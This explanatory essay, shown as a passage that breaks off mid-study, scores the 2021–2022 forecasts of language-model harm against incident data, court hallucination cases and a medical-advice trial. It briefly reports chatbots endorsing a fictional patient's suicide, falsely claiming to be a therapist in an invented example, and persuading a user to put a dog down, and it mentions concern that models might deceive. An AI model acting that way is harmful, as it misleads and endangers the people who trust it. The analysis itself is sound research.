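# How the 2021–2022 forecasts of language model harm compare with what happened

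## What the 2021 and 2022 risk lists predicted

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how likely each word is to follow the words before it, and can use this to continue a piece of text. In 2021 and 2022, when most people had never knowingly used one, several groups of researchers published lists of the harms such programs might cause. These lists, called risk taxonomies, sort possible harms into groups, usually without estimating how likely each one is. The fullest came from DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London that belongs to Google's parent company. It has 21 entries, ranging from insulting language to lost jobs, and marks each one as observed or anticipated. Language models are now part of products that people use every day, so the list can be compared with what has happened since.

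### Language models before ChatGPT

Most of this work was a response to GPT-3, a model that the American company OpenAI announced in 2020. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) gives its size as 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and its training text as 570 gigabytes. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of text. The extra size brought an ability that, as Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) noted in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, nobody had specifically trained for or expected. A user could describe a task in ordinary words and GPT-3 would make a passable attempt at it. DeepMind's large model, Gopher, followed in December 2021. ChatGPT, which let people use a model of this kind through a free chat window,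 appeared in November 2022, after all the lists discussed here.

There was little ordinary use of language models to study when the 2021 and 2022 risk lists were written. OpenAI gave a limited number of people access to GPT-3 through an interface it controlled. Google's search engine already used an earlier model, BERT, as one of its signals, and the software company GitHub had just launched Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code, but neither product held open-ended conversations with the public.

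Researchers had reasons to predict harms early. Bommasani and colleagues argued that audits come too late once companies have settled a model's design and decided how to release it. Some participants in the workshop that Tamkin and colleagues summarised thought the leading developers might have only six to nine months before others reproduced their results, and wanted them to use that lead to set norms for the field. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI had already warned in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, that misuse is hard to foresee because people often use a model in settings its makers never had in mind. They suggested borrowing the method of security analysts, who identify a threat, estimate its likelihood and combine that with its impact.

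### How DeepMind's researchers made their list

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues worked on *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and published it that December. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, shortened and revised its list of risks for a conference in Seoul in June 2022. The same 23 people wrote both, with their names in a different order, so this section calls them the 2021 report and the 2022 paper.

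The 2022 paper explains the method more clearly than the 2021 report. DeepMind researchers from several disciplines first held horizon-scanning workshops, structured discussions to identify early signs of future problems. To fill gaps, they then did an in-depth review of literature from philosophy, political science and gender studies, technical tests of language models, policy papers, civil society reports, and news articles. The 2021 report adds that some risks came from the researchers' own experience, and that they hoped to work with outside partners and affected communities later.

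A list made this way will be most detailed on topics that other researchers have already studied. Social bias in language technology had a large literature by 2021, but Weidinger and colleagues described research on how people behave with powerful conversational systems as "sparse".

They sorted the risks partly by cause, and several of the causes follow from what a language model computes. The model assigns a probability to a sequence of words by multiplying the probability of each word given those before it:

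p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the parameters so that sequences from the training text get a high probability. The formula has no term for truth, decency or privacy. If the training text contains slurs, telephone numbers or popular falsehoods, a model that fits it well will tend to reproduce them, and this accounts for most of the first three risk areas. The other three concern people who deliberately use a model to do harm, people who talk to one and trust it too much, and people who gain or lose when businesses build on it.

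### The 21 risks and their labels

The table gives the areas and risks of the 2021 report, in shortened wording, under the label each one carried that year.

| Risk area | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and social groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information |
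| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information, e.g. in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
| Malicious uses | None | Cheaper and more effective disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyberattacks, weapons or other malicious use; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes from giving an assistant a gender or ethnic identity | Overreliance on, or unsafe use of, systems that seem human; exploiting users' trust, nudging or manipulation |
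| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental harm from operating models; unequal access to benefits | More inequality and worse jobs; undermining creative economies |

Exclusionary norms are assumptions that leave people out, as when a model defines a family as a married man and woman with children. An information hazard is harm from true information. Disinformation is false information that someone made in order to mislead, while misinformation is false without that intent.

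Eleven of the 21 risks carry the label "observed" and ten carry the label "anticipated". Eight of the ten risks in the first three areas have the observed label, compared with three of the eleven in the last three. The most likely explanation is that researchers in 2021 could measure a model's slurs, leaks and errors, but could not yet watch criminals, lonely users or employers use one.

A risk could be labelled "observed" even if no one had been harmed. The 2021 report used the label for a well-documented problem that needed a remedy and ways of measuring it, and the 2022 paper used it for a risk for which there was already evidence from language models. The main example for dangerous medical advice was a test in which practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot about an invented patient, and the chatbot endorsed the patient's suicide. The evidence for stereotyped assistants came largely from voice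 assistants and similar products, and the authors noted that most of these did not yet run on language models.

In 2021, calling a risk "anticipated" meant that researchers still had to establish how likely it was and in what circumstances it would matter. The 2022 paper defines the term more firmly, as a risk that nobody had yet observed but that the authors thought likely enough to deserve attention. Neither paper gives a numerical likelihood for any anticipated risk. The 2022 paper discusses evidence and remedies at length for the observed risks but only outlines the anticipated ones.

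Two labels changed outright between the versions. Disinformation went from anticipated to observed, although the cited evidence barely changed. Both versions cite a student who used GPT-3 to write convincing fake news, and research showing that machine-written news could pass as human-written. Neither cites an actual disinformation campaign run with a large language model. Unequal access to benefits went from observed to anticipated, yet the overview table at the end of the 2022 paper still lists evidence for it. These changes suggest that the labels partly reflected editorial judgement, so it would be a mistake to rely heavily on any single one.

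The authors also rearranged some entries:

- They divided the risk about sensitive information. Leaks joined the observed privacy risk, with the example of working access keys for online services that Copilot had disclosed. Inference stayed anticipated.
- They folded unethical and illegal acts into the entry on material harm.
- They split the exploitation of users' trust into one risk about private information and another about manipulation.

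The abstract still gives the total as 21, though the entries under the paper's headings come to 20.

Weidinger and colleagues predicted the direction of change: "Over time, we expect that more 'anticipated' risks will become 'observed' risks." This is a weak prediction because it gives no number or date, but it shows that they meant the "anticipated" label as a forecast and expected events to test it.

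### What the authors left out

In both versions, the authors deliberately left out some harms that later became prominent. It would be unfair to count those as forecasting failures.

The 2021 and 2022 lists covered risks from operating language models and excluded those from training them, such as the working conditions of data labelers, the hardware supply chain, and the energy used in training, which the 2021 report mentions only in passing. The lists also excluded risks that depend on combining language with another modality, such as images or robot control, so they don't cover faked photographs or cloned voices.

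The 2022 paper also excludes risks that depend on specific applications, such as a chatbot for psychotherapy. The one exception is the general conversational agent, a system that talks with users about anything. The border is blurred in practice. The 2021 report illustrates overreliance with an invented exchange in which an anxious user asks for therapy or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. On a fair reading, the exclusion applies to a product sold as therapy but not to a general chatbot that people turn to for comfort.

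The exclusion based on time is the hardest to apply. The 2021 paper leaves out risks that its authors expected to depend on capabilities several years away, such as those "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art", and any risk that requires superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. It doesn't list the capabilities they had in mind, so a harm that arrived in 2025 might count as either missed or excluded, depending on how distant the technology behind it looked in the summer of 2021. The 2022 wording is somewhat tighter and limits the paper to risks that appear in the best models of the day.

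Weidinger and colleagues also cautioned in the 2021 report that they had probably missed risks that only time would reveal. This caveat does not narrow the report's scope, so a harm they did not name still counts as a miss if it came from operating a text model of roughly the kind that existed then.

### Other warnings from 2021

The earliest of the neighbouring documents, by Tamkin and colleagues, summarises a meeting on 14 October 2020 at which researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities discussed GPT-3. Participants could report what people said but not who said it. The summary includes disagreements that a taxonomy would have left out. Participants differed on whether automated disinformation would be cheaper than paying people to write it, and agreed that someone should measure the costs. On bias, they discussed filters, better training data and human feedback, but thought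 none of these would fully solve the problem. They worried about who would decide which jobs to automate, and expected effects on essay writing in schools. Their broadest warning was that GPT-3 accepts any text as input, which makes it impossible to work out in advance everything it might do. One of the closing research questions, whether to worry more about profit-seekers producing low-grade spam or states producing persuasive propaganda, is in effect a forecasting problem.

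In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) questioned the race to build ever larger language models. The largest model they list for 2019 had 8.3 billion parameters, and the largest for early 2021 had about 1.6 trillion. They put environmental harm and financial cost first, citing an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. They objected that the people who suffer most from climate change are seldom the people the models serve. They also warned that developers were collecting more text than anyone could document, and that this text over-represents dominant and often prejudiced views. The title refers to their claim that a model strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, so they may trust text for which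 no one is accountable. The paper became famous before it was published, when Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote on Twitter in December 2020 that Google had fired her after a dispute over it. Searches for "large language models" rose sharply the following week, according to Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models and the Future of AI Ethics* (2021).

The claim about meaning was disputed at the time. Bommasani and colleagues tentatively concluded that it might be too early to doubt that future models could understand language. Much of the forecast of harm doesn't depend on this claim, because fluent text can mislead people whether or not the system that produced it understands anything.

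The report by Bommasani and colleagues had more than 100 authors at Stanford, who wrote its 26 sections in separate groups and did not all hold the same views. They coined the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They worried most that many products would depend on a few models. A flaw in the underlying model passes to everything built on it, and its developers may not know the flaw is there, because the model's abilities emerge from training rather than deliberate design. They expected misuse to grow as generated content became better, cheaper and easier to personalise. They also named deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) made to harass people, which were outside the scope of DeepMind's report. Other concerns were the concentration of power in a few companies and the possibility that later models might deceive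 or plan strategically. They were cautious about prediction, and wrote that it is easier to reason about a particular system with particular users than about a model that others can adapt to unforeseen purposes.

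## How to score a list of risks against what happened

Ticking off each harm that has since occurred is a weak test of a list of risks, because a list like the one by Weidinger and colleagues can hardly fail it. They gave no probabilities or dates, did not estimate how large the harms would be and named none that they thought unlikely. One case is enough for a tick, and adding harms to the list can only increase the number of ticks. So many people now use language models that almost any harm a sensible researcher could imagine has probably happened to somebody.

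### What probabilities would have allowed

Forecasters in other fields get round this by stating probabilities. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Write each forecast as a probability p between 0 and 1, and each outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for N forecasts is the average squared gap between the two:

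Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pN − oN)²] / N

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

Suppose that in 2021 three people forecast whether each of four harms would occur by the end of 2025. The people, harms and numbers in this table are all invented.

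| | Did it happen? | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | Yes | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Harm B | Yes | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| Harm C | No | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Harm D | No | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| Brier score | | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Ana's score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01) / 4, or about 0.07. Ben was sure that everything would happen, so counting the harms each person correctly predicted gives Ben full marks, two out of two. Ben's Brier score is the worst of the three, behind even Chloe's, whose forecasts gave no information.

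Nobody can work out such a score for the 2021 report. Treating Weidinger and colleagues like Ben would be unfair, because they never said that all of their anticipated risks would happen. Choosing probabilities for them now would be guesswork, influenced by knowledge of what happened. Many of the entries are also too vague to grade. For example, "Cheaper and more effective disinformation" has no threshold or deadline. A gradable version might read, "Before the end of 2025, a large social media company will report removing a network of at least 1,000 accounts that used a language model to write its posts."

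Even if the forecasts had included probabilities, the Brier score would have counted every harm equally. A forecaster could do well on 20 minor nuisances, miss the one harm that ruined lives, and still get a fairly good score.

### A verdict on five points

Each of the eight case sections that follow therefore ends with a short verdict, which answers the same five questions:

1. Did Weidinger and colleagues name the harm in either version of their list, miss it, or deliberately leave it out of scope?
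2. Did they label it observed or anticipated?
3. Had it occurred by December 2026? A laboratory test in which a model misbehaves is not enough. The harm has to have reached people outside the test.
4. Did it come about in the way they predicted, with the kind of system, the kind of culprit and the steps they described?
5. Did they give it the right weight? An over-weighted harm got more attention than the later evidence supports, and an under-weighted harm got less.

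A vague list is most likely to fail the fourth question, and failing it has practical consequences. Suppose a homeowner expects burglars to pick the front lock and buys a better one. If they come in through a window, having been right about burglary has helped the homeowner little.

The weight the list gives each harm is the hardest to judge, because neither version ranks its entries. It has to be inferred from how many entries a harm received, whether the authors discussed it at length or only outlined it, and how much evidence they gathered. The verdicts are editorial judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with some of them on the same evidence.

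### Researchers' lists compared with incident reports

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a numerical score. It compares the risks that experts write about with those reported in the news. It takes researchers' concerns from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which held 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. It takes events from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held 869 incidents in January 2025 and whose volunteer editors group media reports by incident. It also includes 37,401 mentions of risk from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models.

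Rao and colleagues sorted all three collections into the same seven areas. MIT researchers had built this scheme by adding a seventh area, for AI systems that fail or aren't capable enough, to DeepMind's 2021 list. People had already labeled the repository's risks by hand. For the incidents, Rao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o read each description three times, and kept a category only if the model chose it at least twice. When they tested the model on the repository, its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time.

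The last column of this table shows the first share divided by the second, so a number above 1 means that an area makes up a larger share of the researchers' lists than of the incident reports.

| Risk area | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 18% | 4% | 4.5 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 7% | 2% | 3.5 |
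| Privacy and security | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |
| Malicious use | 17% | 22% | 0.8 |
| Misinformation | 6% | 13% | 0.5 |

The remaining two areas (discrimination and toxicity, and failures of AI systems) make up 51% of the incidents and, by subtraction, about 40% of the researchers' risks. Developers were further off on misuse than the researchers were. Only 4% of the risks developers mentioned involved misuse, while 44% involved bias and toxic content, which accounted for 27% of incidents.

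Rao and colleagues call the shortfall on misuse and misinformation a blind spot. Yet they describe the researchers' heavy attention to socioeconomic harm as "forward-looking", because such harm builds up slowly and seldom makes the news. They may well be right, but if news reports underrepresent slow harms, they also inflate the share of every other harm, including fraud, and this may explain some of the blind spot.

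A more basic problem with the ratios is that an entry in the repository is a kind of harm, while an entry in the database is an event. A researcher needs to name fraud only once, but the editors can add a record for every fraud that newspapers report. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents, or about 130, but a list of risks would not need 130 entries on fraud. Some of the ratios also rest on small numbers. Overreliance accounted for 2% of the 869 incidents, or about 17, so moving a few of them to another category would change its figure considerably.

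The figures also don't measure forecasts from 2021. The repository pools frameworks from many years, and some of their entries are observations rather than predictions, such as one that criminals are already using fake identities made with generative AI. Some of the incidents involve older kinds of AI, such as a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and an image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll. The data end in January 2025, before most of the recent growth in AI agents. The table is decent evidence that experts as a group wrote too little about deception by AI and by people using it, relative to what journalists later found, but it doesn't show whether DeepMind's researchers did.

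### What changes when only generative AI counts

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) excluded older systems in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They took the incidents in the AI Incident Database and a second public collection, AIAAIC, and kept only the 499 in which a system that generates text, images, audio or video was at fault. Two of the researchers then classified these by hand, compared notes and settled every disagreement.

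Malicious use was the most common cause, contributing to 198 of the incidents (40%). Hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, contributed to 56 (11%). An incident could have several causes. When AI-generated falsehoods reached a court, for instance, Li and colleagues recorded both the model's hallucination and the user's failure to check.

Their breakdown by type of output matters more for judging the 2021 list. Systems that produced text were at fault in 219 incidents. The other 280, or 56%, involved images, video, audio or several of these together. Malicious use was the most common cause for every type of output except text, where hallucination was prominent. DeepMind's researchers had confined themselves to language, so the total for malicious use, much of which came from deepfakes, doesn't show that they underestimated it. The case sections have to separate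 malicious uses of text from those involving faces and voices.

Velázquez and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a very different pattern when they used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. According to Li and colleagues, most of the harm in that study was not malicious, and the great majority of incidents harmed the system's user. In the generative AI incidents, most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system, such as the unwitting subject of a fake pornographic image. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative AI and earlier AI. That is plausible, though the two teams also classified their incidents by different methods.

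Category names can also mislead. Both teams found that harm to "autonomy" was the most common kind, yet overreliance and loss of human agency account for only 2% of incidents in the comparison by Rao and colleagues. Most of this contradiction probably comes from the different labels, since many of the autonomy harms that Li and colleagues counted were impersonations, which MIT's scheme places under fraud.

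Another dataset, *RealHarm*, shows how much the results depend on the rule for inclusion. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work at Giskard, a company that sells AI testing tools, studied what goes wrong for companies that offer chatbots. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 conversations with text-only systems. Misinformation was the largest category, at more than a third. But they included a case only if substantial parts of the conversation were public and the failure could hurt the company running the system. A swindler's private use of a chatbot to draft letters would not meet those conditions, so the low share of crime in their data is not evidence that such crime is rare.

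By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database listed 988 incidents with a classification under MIT's scheme:

| Risk area | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 283 | 29% |
| Failures of AI systems | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Overreliance, socioeconomic and environmental harm (by subtraction) | 40 | 4% |

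Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 193 incidents. Compared with January 2025, malicious use has risen from 22% to 29%, while discrimination and toxicity has fallen from 27% to 22%. The direction of change fits the spread of deepfakes, but its exact size is unreliable because different automatic procedures produced the two sets of classifications and the 988 incidents are not the whole database.

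The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the database's reports. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of how reliable such classification is, in which two expert reviewers and eight models classified the same 10 incidents. Several models matched the experts' agreed choice of risk area about as well as the experts had matched each other. But the two experts agreed little on severity before they talked, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but the result is a reason to be wary of any ranking that multiplies the number of incidents by their severity.

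### What incident counts leave out

All of these studies start from reported events, which makes them subject to reporting bias, since some events are more likely to come to light than others. Li and colleagues expect too many reports of sensational or easily understood harms, such as a deepfake of a well-known person, and too few of mistakes in how companies collect data or build safeguards, because companies have little reason to publicise them. Employees and students who use AI against the rules have good reason to keep quiet about it. The coders also had to fill gaps in the reports. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, the coders could not tell whether that was the wrong decision, so they assumed the worst, as they did in all such cases.

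Definitions of an incident also vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The paper also lists open questions, including whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a chatbot gave the same dangerous medical answer to 10,000 people, an editor could reasonably record one incident or 10,000. Another open question is how to reconcile categories designed for future risks with records of past events, which is the difficulty with the ratios above.

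The counts also don't measure risk, which is the number of harmful events divided by the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. No public database has the second figure. If reports of harmful chatbot advice doubled while chatbot use grew tenfold, there would be more victims, but the risk in any one conversation would have fallen by four fifths. The total would help a regulator plan a complaints service, but someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a rash needs the rate.

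The databases' largest gap is in slow harms, because they define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition adds that it must be sudden. These definitions exclude an illustrator's loss of commissions over three years, a gradual rise in electricity demand, and a student's failure to learn to write an argument. Li and colleagues note that some of these cumulative harms, such as weaker critical thinking and psychological isolation, may fall mainly on users, which would change their finding about who gets hurt. Because the databases miss slow harms, the low share of incidents involving socioeconomic harm can't show that researchers over-weighted it. Employment figures, earnings and energy records are better evidence for socioeconomic harms, and the case section on those harms relies on them.

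The last distortion comes from self-defeating warnings, which lead people to prevent the harm they describe. If a developer reads that models can leak telephone numbers and removes the numbers from the training text, the leaks don't happen and the forecast looks like a false alarm. But the forecaster claimed only that the harm would occur if nobody acted, and that claim can't be tested directly once somebody has acted.

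A warning can prevent the harm it predicts, but this is also a convenient excuse, since anyone can say it of any failed prediction. Two kinds of evidence make the claim credible. One is a specific countermeasure that people adopted because of the warning, or at least after it. The other is the harm appearing in places where nobody took the precaution, for instance in models released without safeguards. If both are missing, the simpler explanation is that the forecaster overestimated the risk.

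### Did the early warnings come true?

In June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both lost their jobs at Google, responded in the *Washington Post* that this was "exactly what we had warned would happen back in 2020", according to AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022). They had said that readers would see a mind behind fluent text, and an engineer who worked with the system did. Their forecast scores well on whether the problem was named, whether it occurred and whether it came about in the predicted way. But one engineer's belief can't show how common the mistake would become or how much harm it would do.

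*The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true*, a 2026 article that the user thdr posted to a technology forum, makes a broader claim. It credits the "stochastic parrots" paper with five correct warnings, about understanding, bias, environmental impact, training data that nobody can audit, and the cultural power of a few companies.

Several of these described 2021 at least as much as they predicted the future. The paper already had evidence of skewed training text and high energy use, so being right about those took a different skill from forecasting. The claim about understanding is not a forecast of harm. Forum readers attacked it most, arguing that models now prove theorems and carry out complex tasks. Another reader objected that the article turns possibilities the paper had only raised into firm predictions. What people now mean by "stochastic parrot" may also have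 little to do with whether the paper's warnings were sound. Bender (2026), in the May post *Stochastic Parrots*, describes watching the phrase spread on social media for five years, at first out of a linguist's curiosity.

Le Jeune and colleagues say that researchers who derive risks from theory, regulations and company policies may stress some dangers too much and overlook others that appear once products are in use. The low share of misinformation in researchers' lists supports this criticism. But misinformation, the largest category in Le Jeune and colleagues' data, was on DeepMind's 2021 list and labeled "observed", so their evidence counts against the emphasis of such lists more than their coverage. Their measure of importance is also narrow. Damage to a company's reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of their incidents, and priorities based on that damage would be no more useful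 to a translator who lost work than priorities based on theory.

Others would object to scoring a risk list against what happened, and would instead judge it by whether it led anyone to do something useful. A fire inspector who lists 12 hazards in a building has not predicted 12 fires, and isn't wrong if the building is still standing a year later. Bender and colleagues recommended ways to reduce the risks they listed, and Weidinger and colleagues also wrote partly to direct research and remedies. One reader in the forum discussion made a similar comparison with security testing, where one team looks for holes and another repairs them.

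The objection is strong against grading the lists on likelihood, which they did not estimate, but weaker against grading them on emphasis. An inspector has limited time and the owner has limited money, so if the report has ten pages on the curtains and one line on the wiring, the owner can fairly complain when the wiring catches fire. Weidinger and colleagues also went further than an inspector would when they wrote that they expected more of the anticipated risks to become observed ones. It is reasonable to hold them to that, and to check whether they described how each harm would come about well enough for someone to have prevented it.

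## False answers in law, medicine and everyday use

In the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues expected false answers to be a lasting problem, because a language model learns which text is likely, and likely text can be false.

### Why likely text can be false

Removing lies, jokes and fiction from the training text would not be enough to prevent false answers. In one example from the forecasts, a model learns only from true sentences, including "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It may then assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", whether or not she does, because the sentence follows the same pattern.

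A true sentence can also look almost the same as a false one. BERT and another early model, ELMo, did not reliably distinguish "birds can fly" from "birds cannot fly". Other sentences, such as "Obama is president", are true only at certain times, and the training text often leaves out the date. Weidinger and colleagues also described a bias towards familiar names. GPT-3 often gave a common answer such as "America" when the correct one was a little-known place in Namibia.

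Their account leads to three claims that later evidence can check:

- Making models larger would not be enough to stop the errors.
- A model that is right 99% of the time may do more harm than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it.
- Bad advice in fields such as medicine and law would cause material harm, such as an injury or a financial loss.

### Larger models and models that search

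The two versions of the list differ on whether larger models were more truthful. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues cited TruthfulQA, a test on which larger models did worse. In the 2022 paper, they wrote that larger models did better on balance at factual questions, and cited TruthfulQA only as evidence that these models still had trouble with common misconceptions.

Both statements can be true. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong because they believe a popular myth. A larger model fits its training text more closely, which helps with most facts but can make it more likely to repeat a myth found on thousands of web pages. Results on such questions poorly predict accuracy on ordinary ones, so the 2022 wording was the better summary.

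Developers made models larger but also connected them to search engines and document collections, so nobody can test the claim about size in isolation. Weidinger and colleagues had recommended such connections in 2022, pointing to OpenAI's experimental WebGPT, which gave better answers when it searched the web and cited what it found. If errors persist even with this help, then increasing size alone was not enough to eliminate them.

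Language models still give false answers. Legal research products look up real documents before they answer, yet Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that the products hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). On news topics, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that the rate of false claims by chatbots rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025, then fell to about 29% in January 2026, according to Elite Content Marketer's *ai hallucination statistics*, a compilation on a marketing site. In a March 2025 test by the Tow Center, a journalism research institute, one AI search tool got 94% of its citations wrong.

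These figures come from different tests, so they can't be combined into one error rate. They also don't show how much search or reasoning (the intermediate steps that newer models work through before answering) has helped. Measuring that would require testing the same model on the same questions with and without each feature. But the figures do show that models with search still make many errors, since a model can pick an unreliable page or misreport a good one.

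A model can become more accurate and also hallucinate more. According to the same compilation, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8, with a hallucination rate 6% higher. This can happen when a newer model attempts questions the older one would have declined. For example, an older model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, get 10 wrong and decline 30, while a newer one answers 70 correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 15.

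Weidinger and colleagues were right about size, though almost any error rate above zero would have confirmed their claim.

### Invented citations in court and in science

Court filings are a good place to look for hallucinations because anyone with access to legal records can check whether a cited case exists. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury case against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to find precedents. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

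In June 2023 the judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. This account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin started in 2025. The database includes a case, with a few exceptions, only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material.

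Charlotin had identified 2,334 such cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

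The decline is probably smaller than it looks. Those quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin therefore seems to have added some 230 older cases after the year ended, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. More lawyers also use AI now. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If cases are falling while use grows, the rate of error per filing is falling faster than the number of cases.

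The count also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. A database search will expose an invented case, but finding a false description of a real case requires reading the opinion, as Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents found made-up quotations in an AI-revised brief. The lawyer's corrected version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false accounts of what the cases had decided. If such errors are replacing invented cases, the count will overstate progress.

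Weidinger and colleagues had imagined a different route to harm in law, where a user might, for example, get a wrong answer about which drugs or weapons are legal to own and unknowingly commit a crime. They did not describe people passing invented law on to a court. Hicks notes that most of the people in Charlotin's cases represented themselves. Some may have lost money or a fair hearing by relying on a chatbot, but much of the harm falls on others. In a ruling described in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), New York judge Linda Kevins pointed to the time and money that opponents and courts waste. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file hallucinations still win because they were right on the merits.

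Invented references seem to survive more easily in scientific papers than in court, where an opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated, which would be more than one in a thousand of that year's references in the sample. Screening by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. The false references also gave extra credit to scholars who were already prominent, which is consistent with the bias towards familiar names.

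### Medical advice

In a medical example, Weidinger and colleagues imagined a user who asks a chatbot whether a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision are serious. The chatbot replies that the user probably has a hangover, although the symptoms are those of an aneurysm, a weak spot in a blood vessel that can burst. Something very similar later happened in an experiment.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten descriptions and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants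 to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of them used internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users on the course of action, and its odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

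| Model | Right course of action, working alone | Relevant condition, working alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The last two columns show part of what went wrong. Participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added more later. Many participants also failed to use a correct suggestion when they got one. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were not much more likely to be right.

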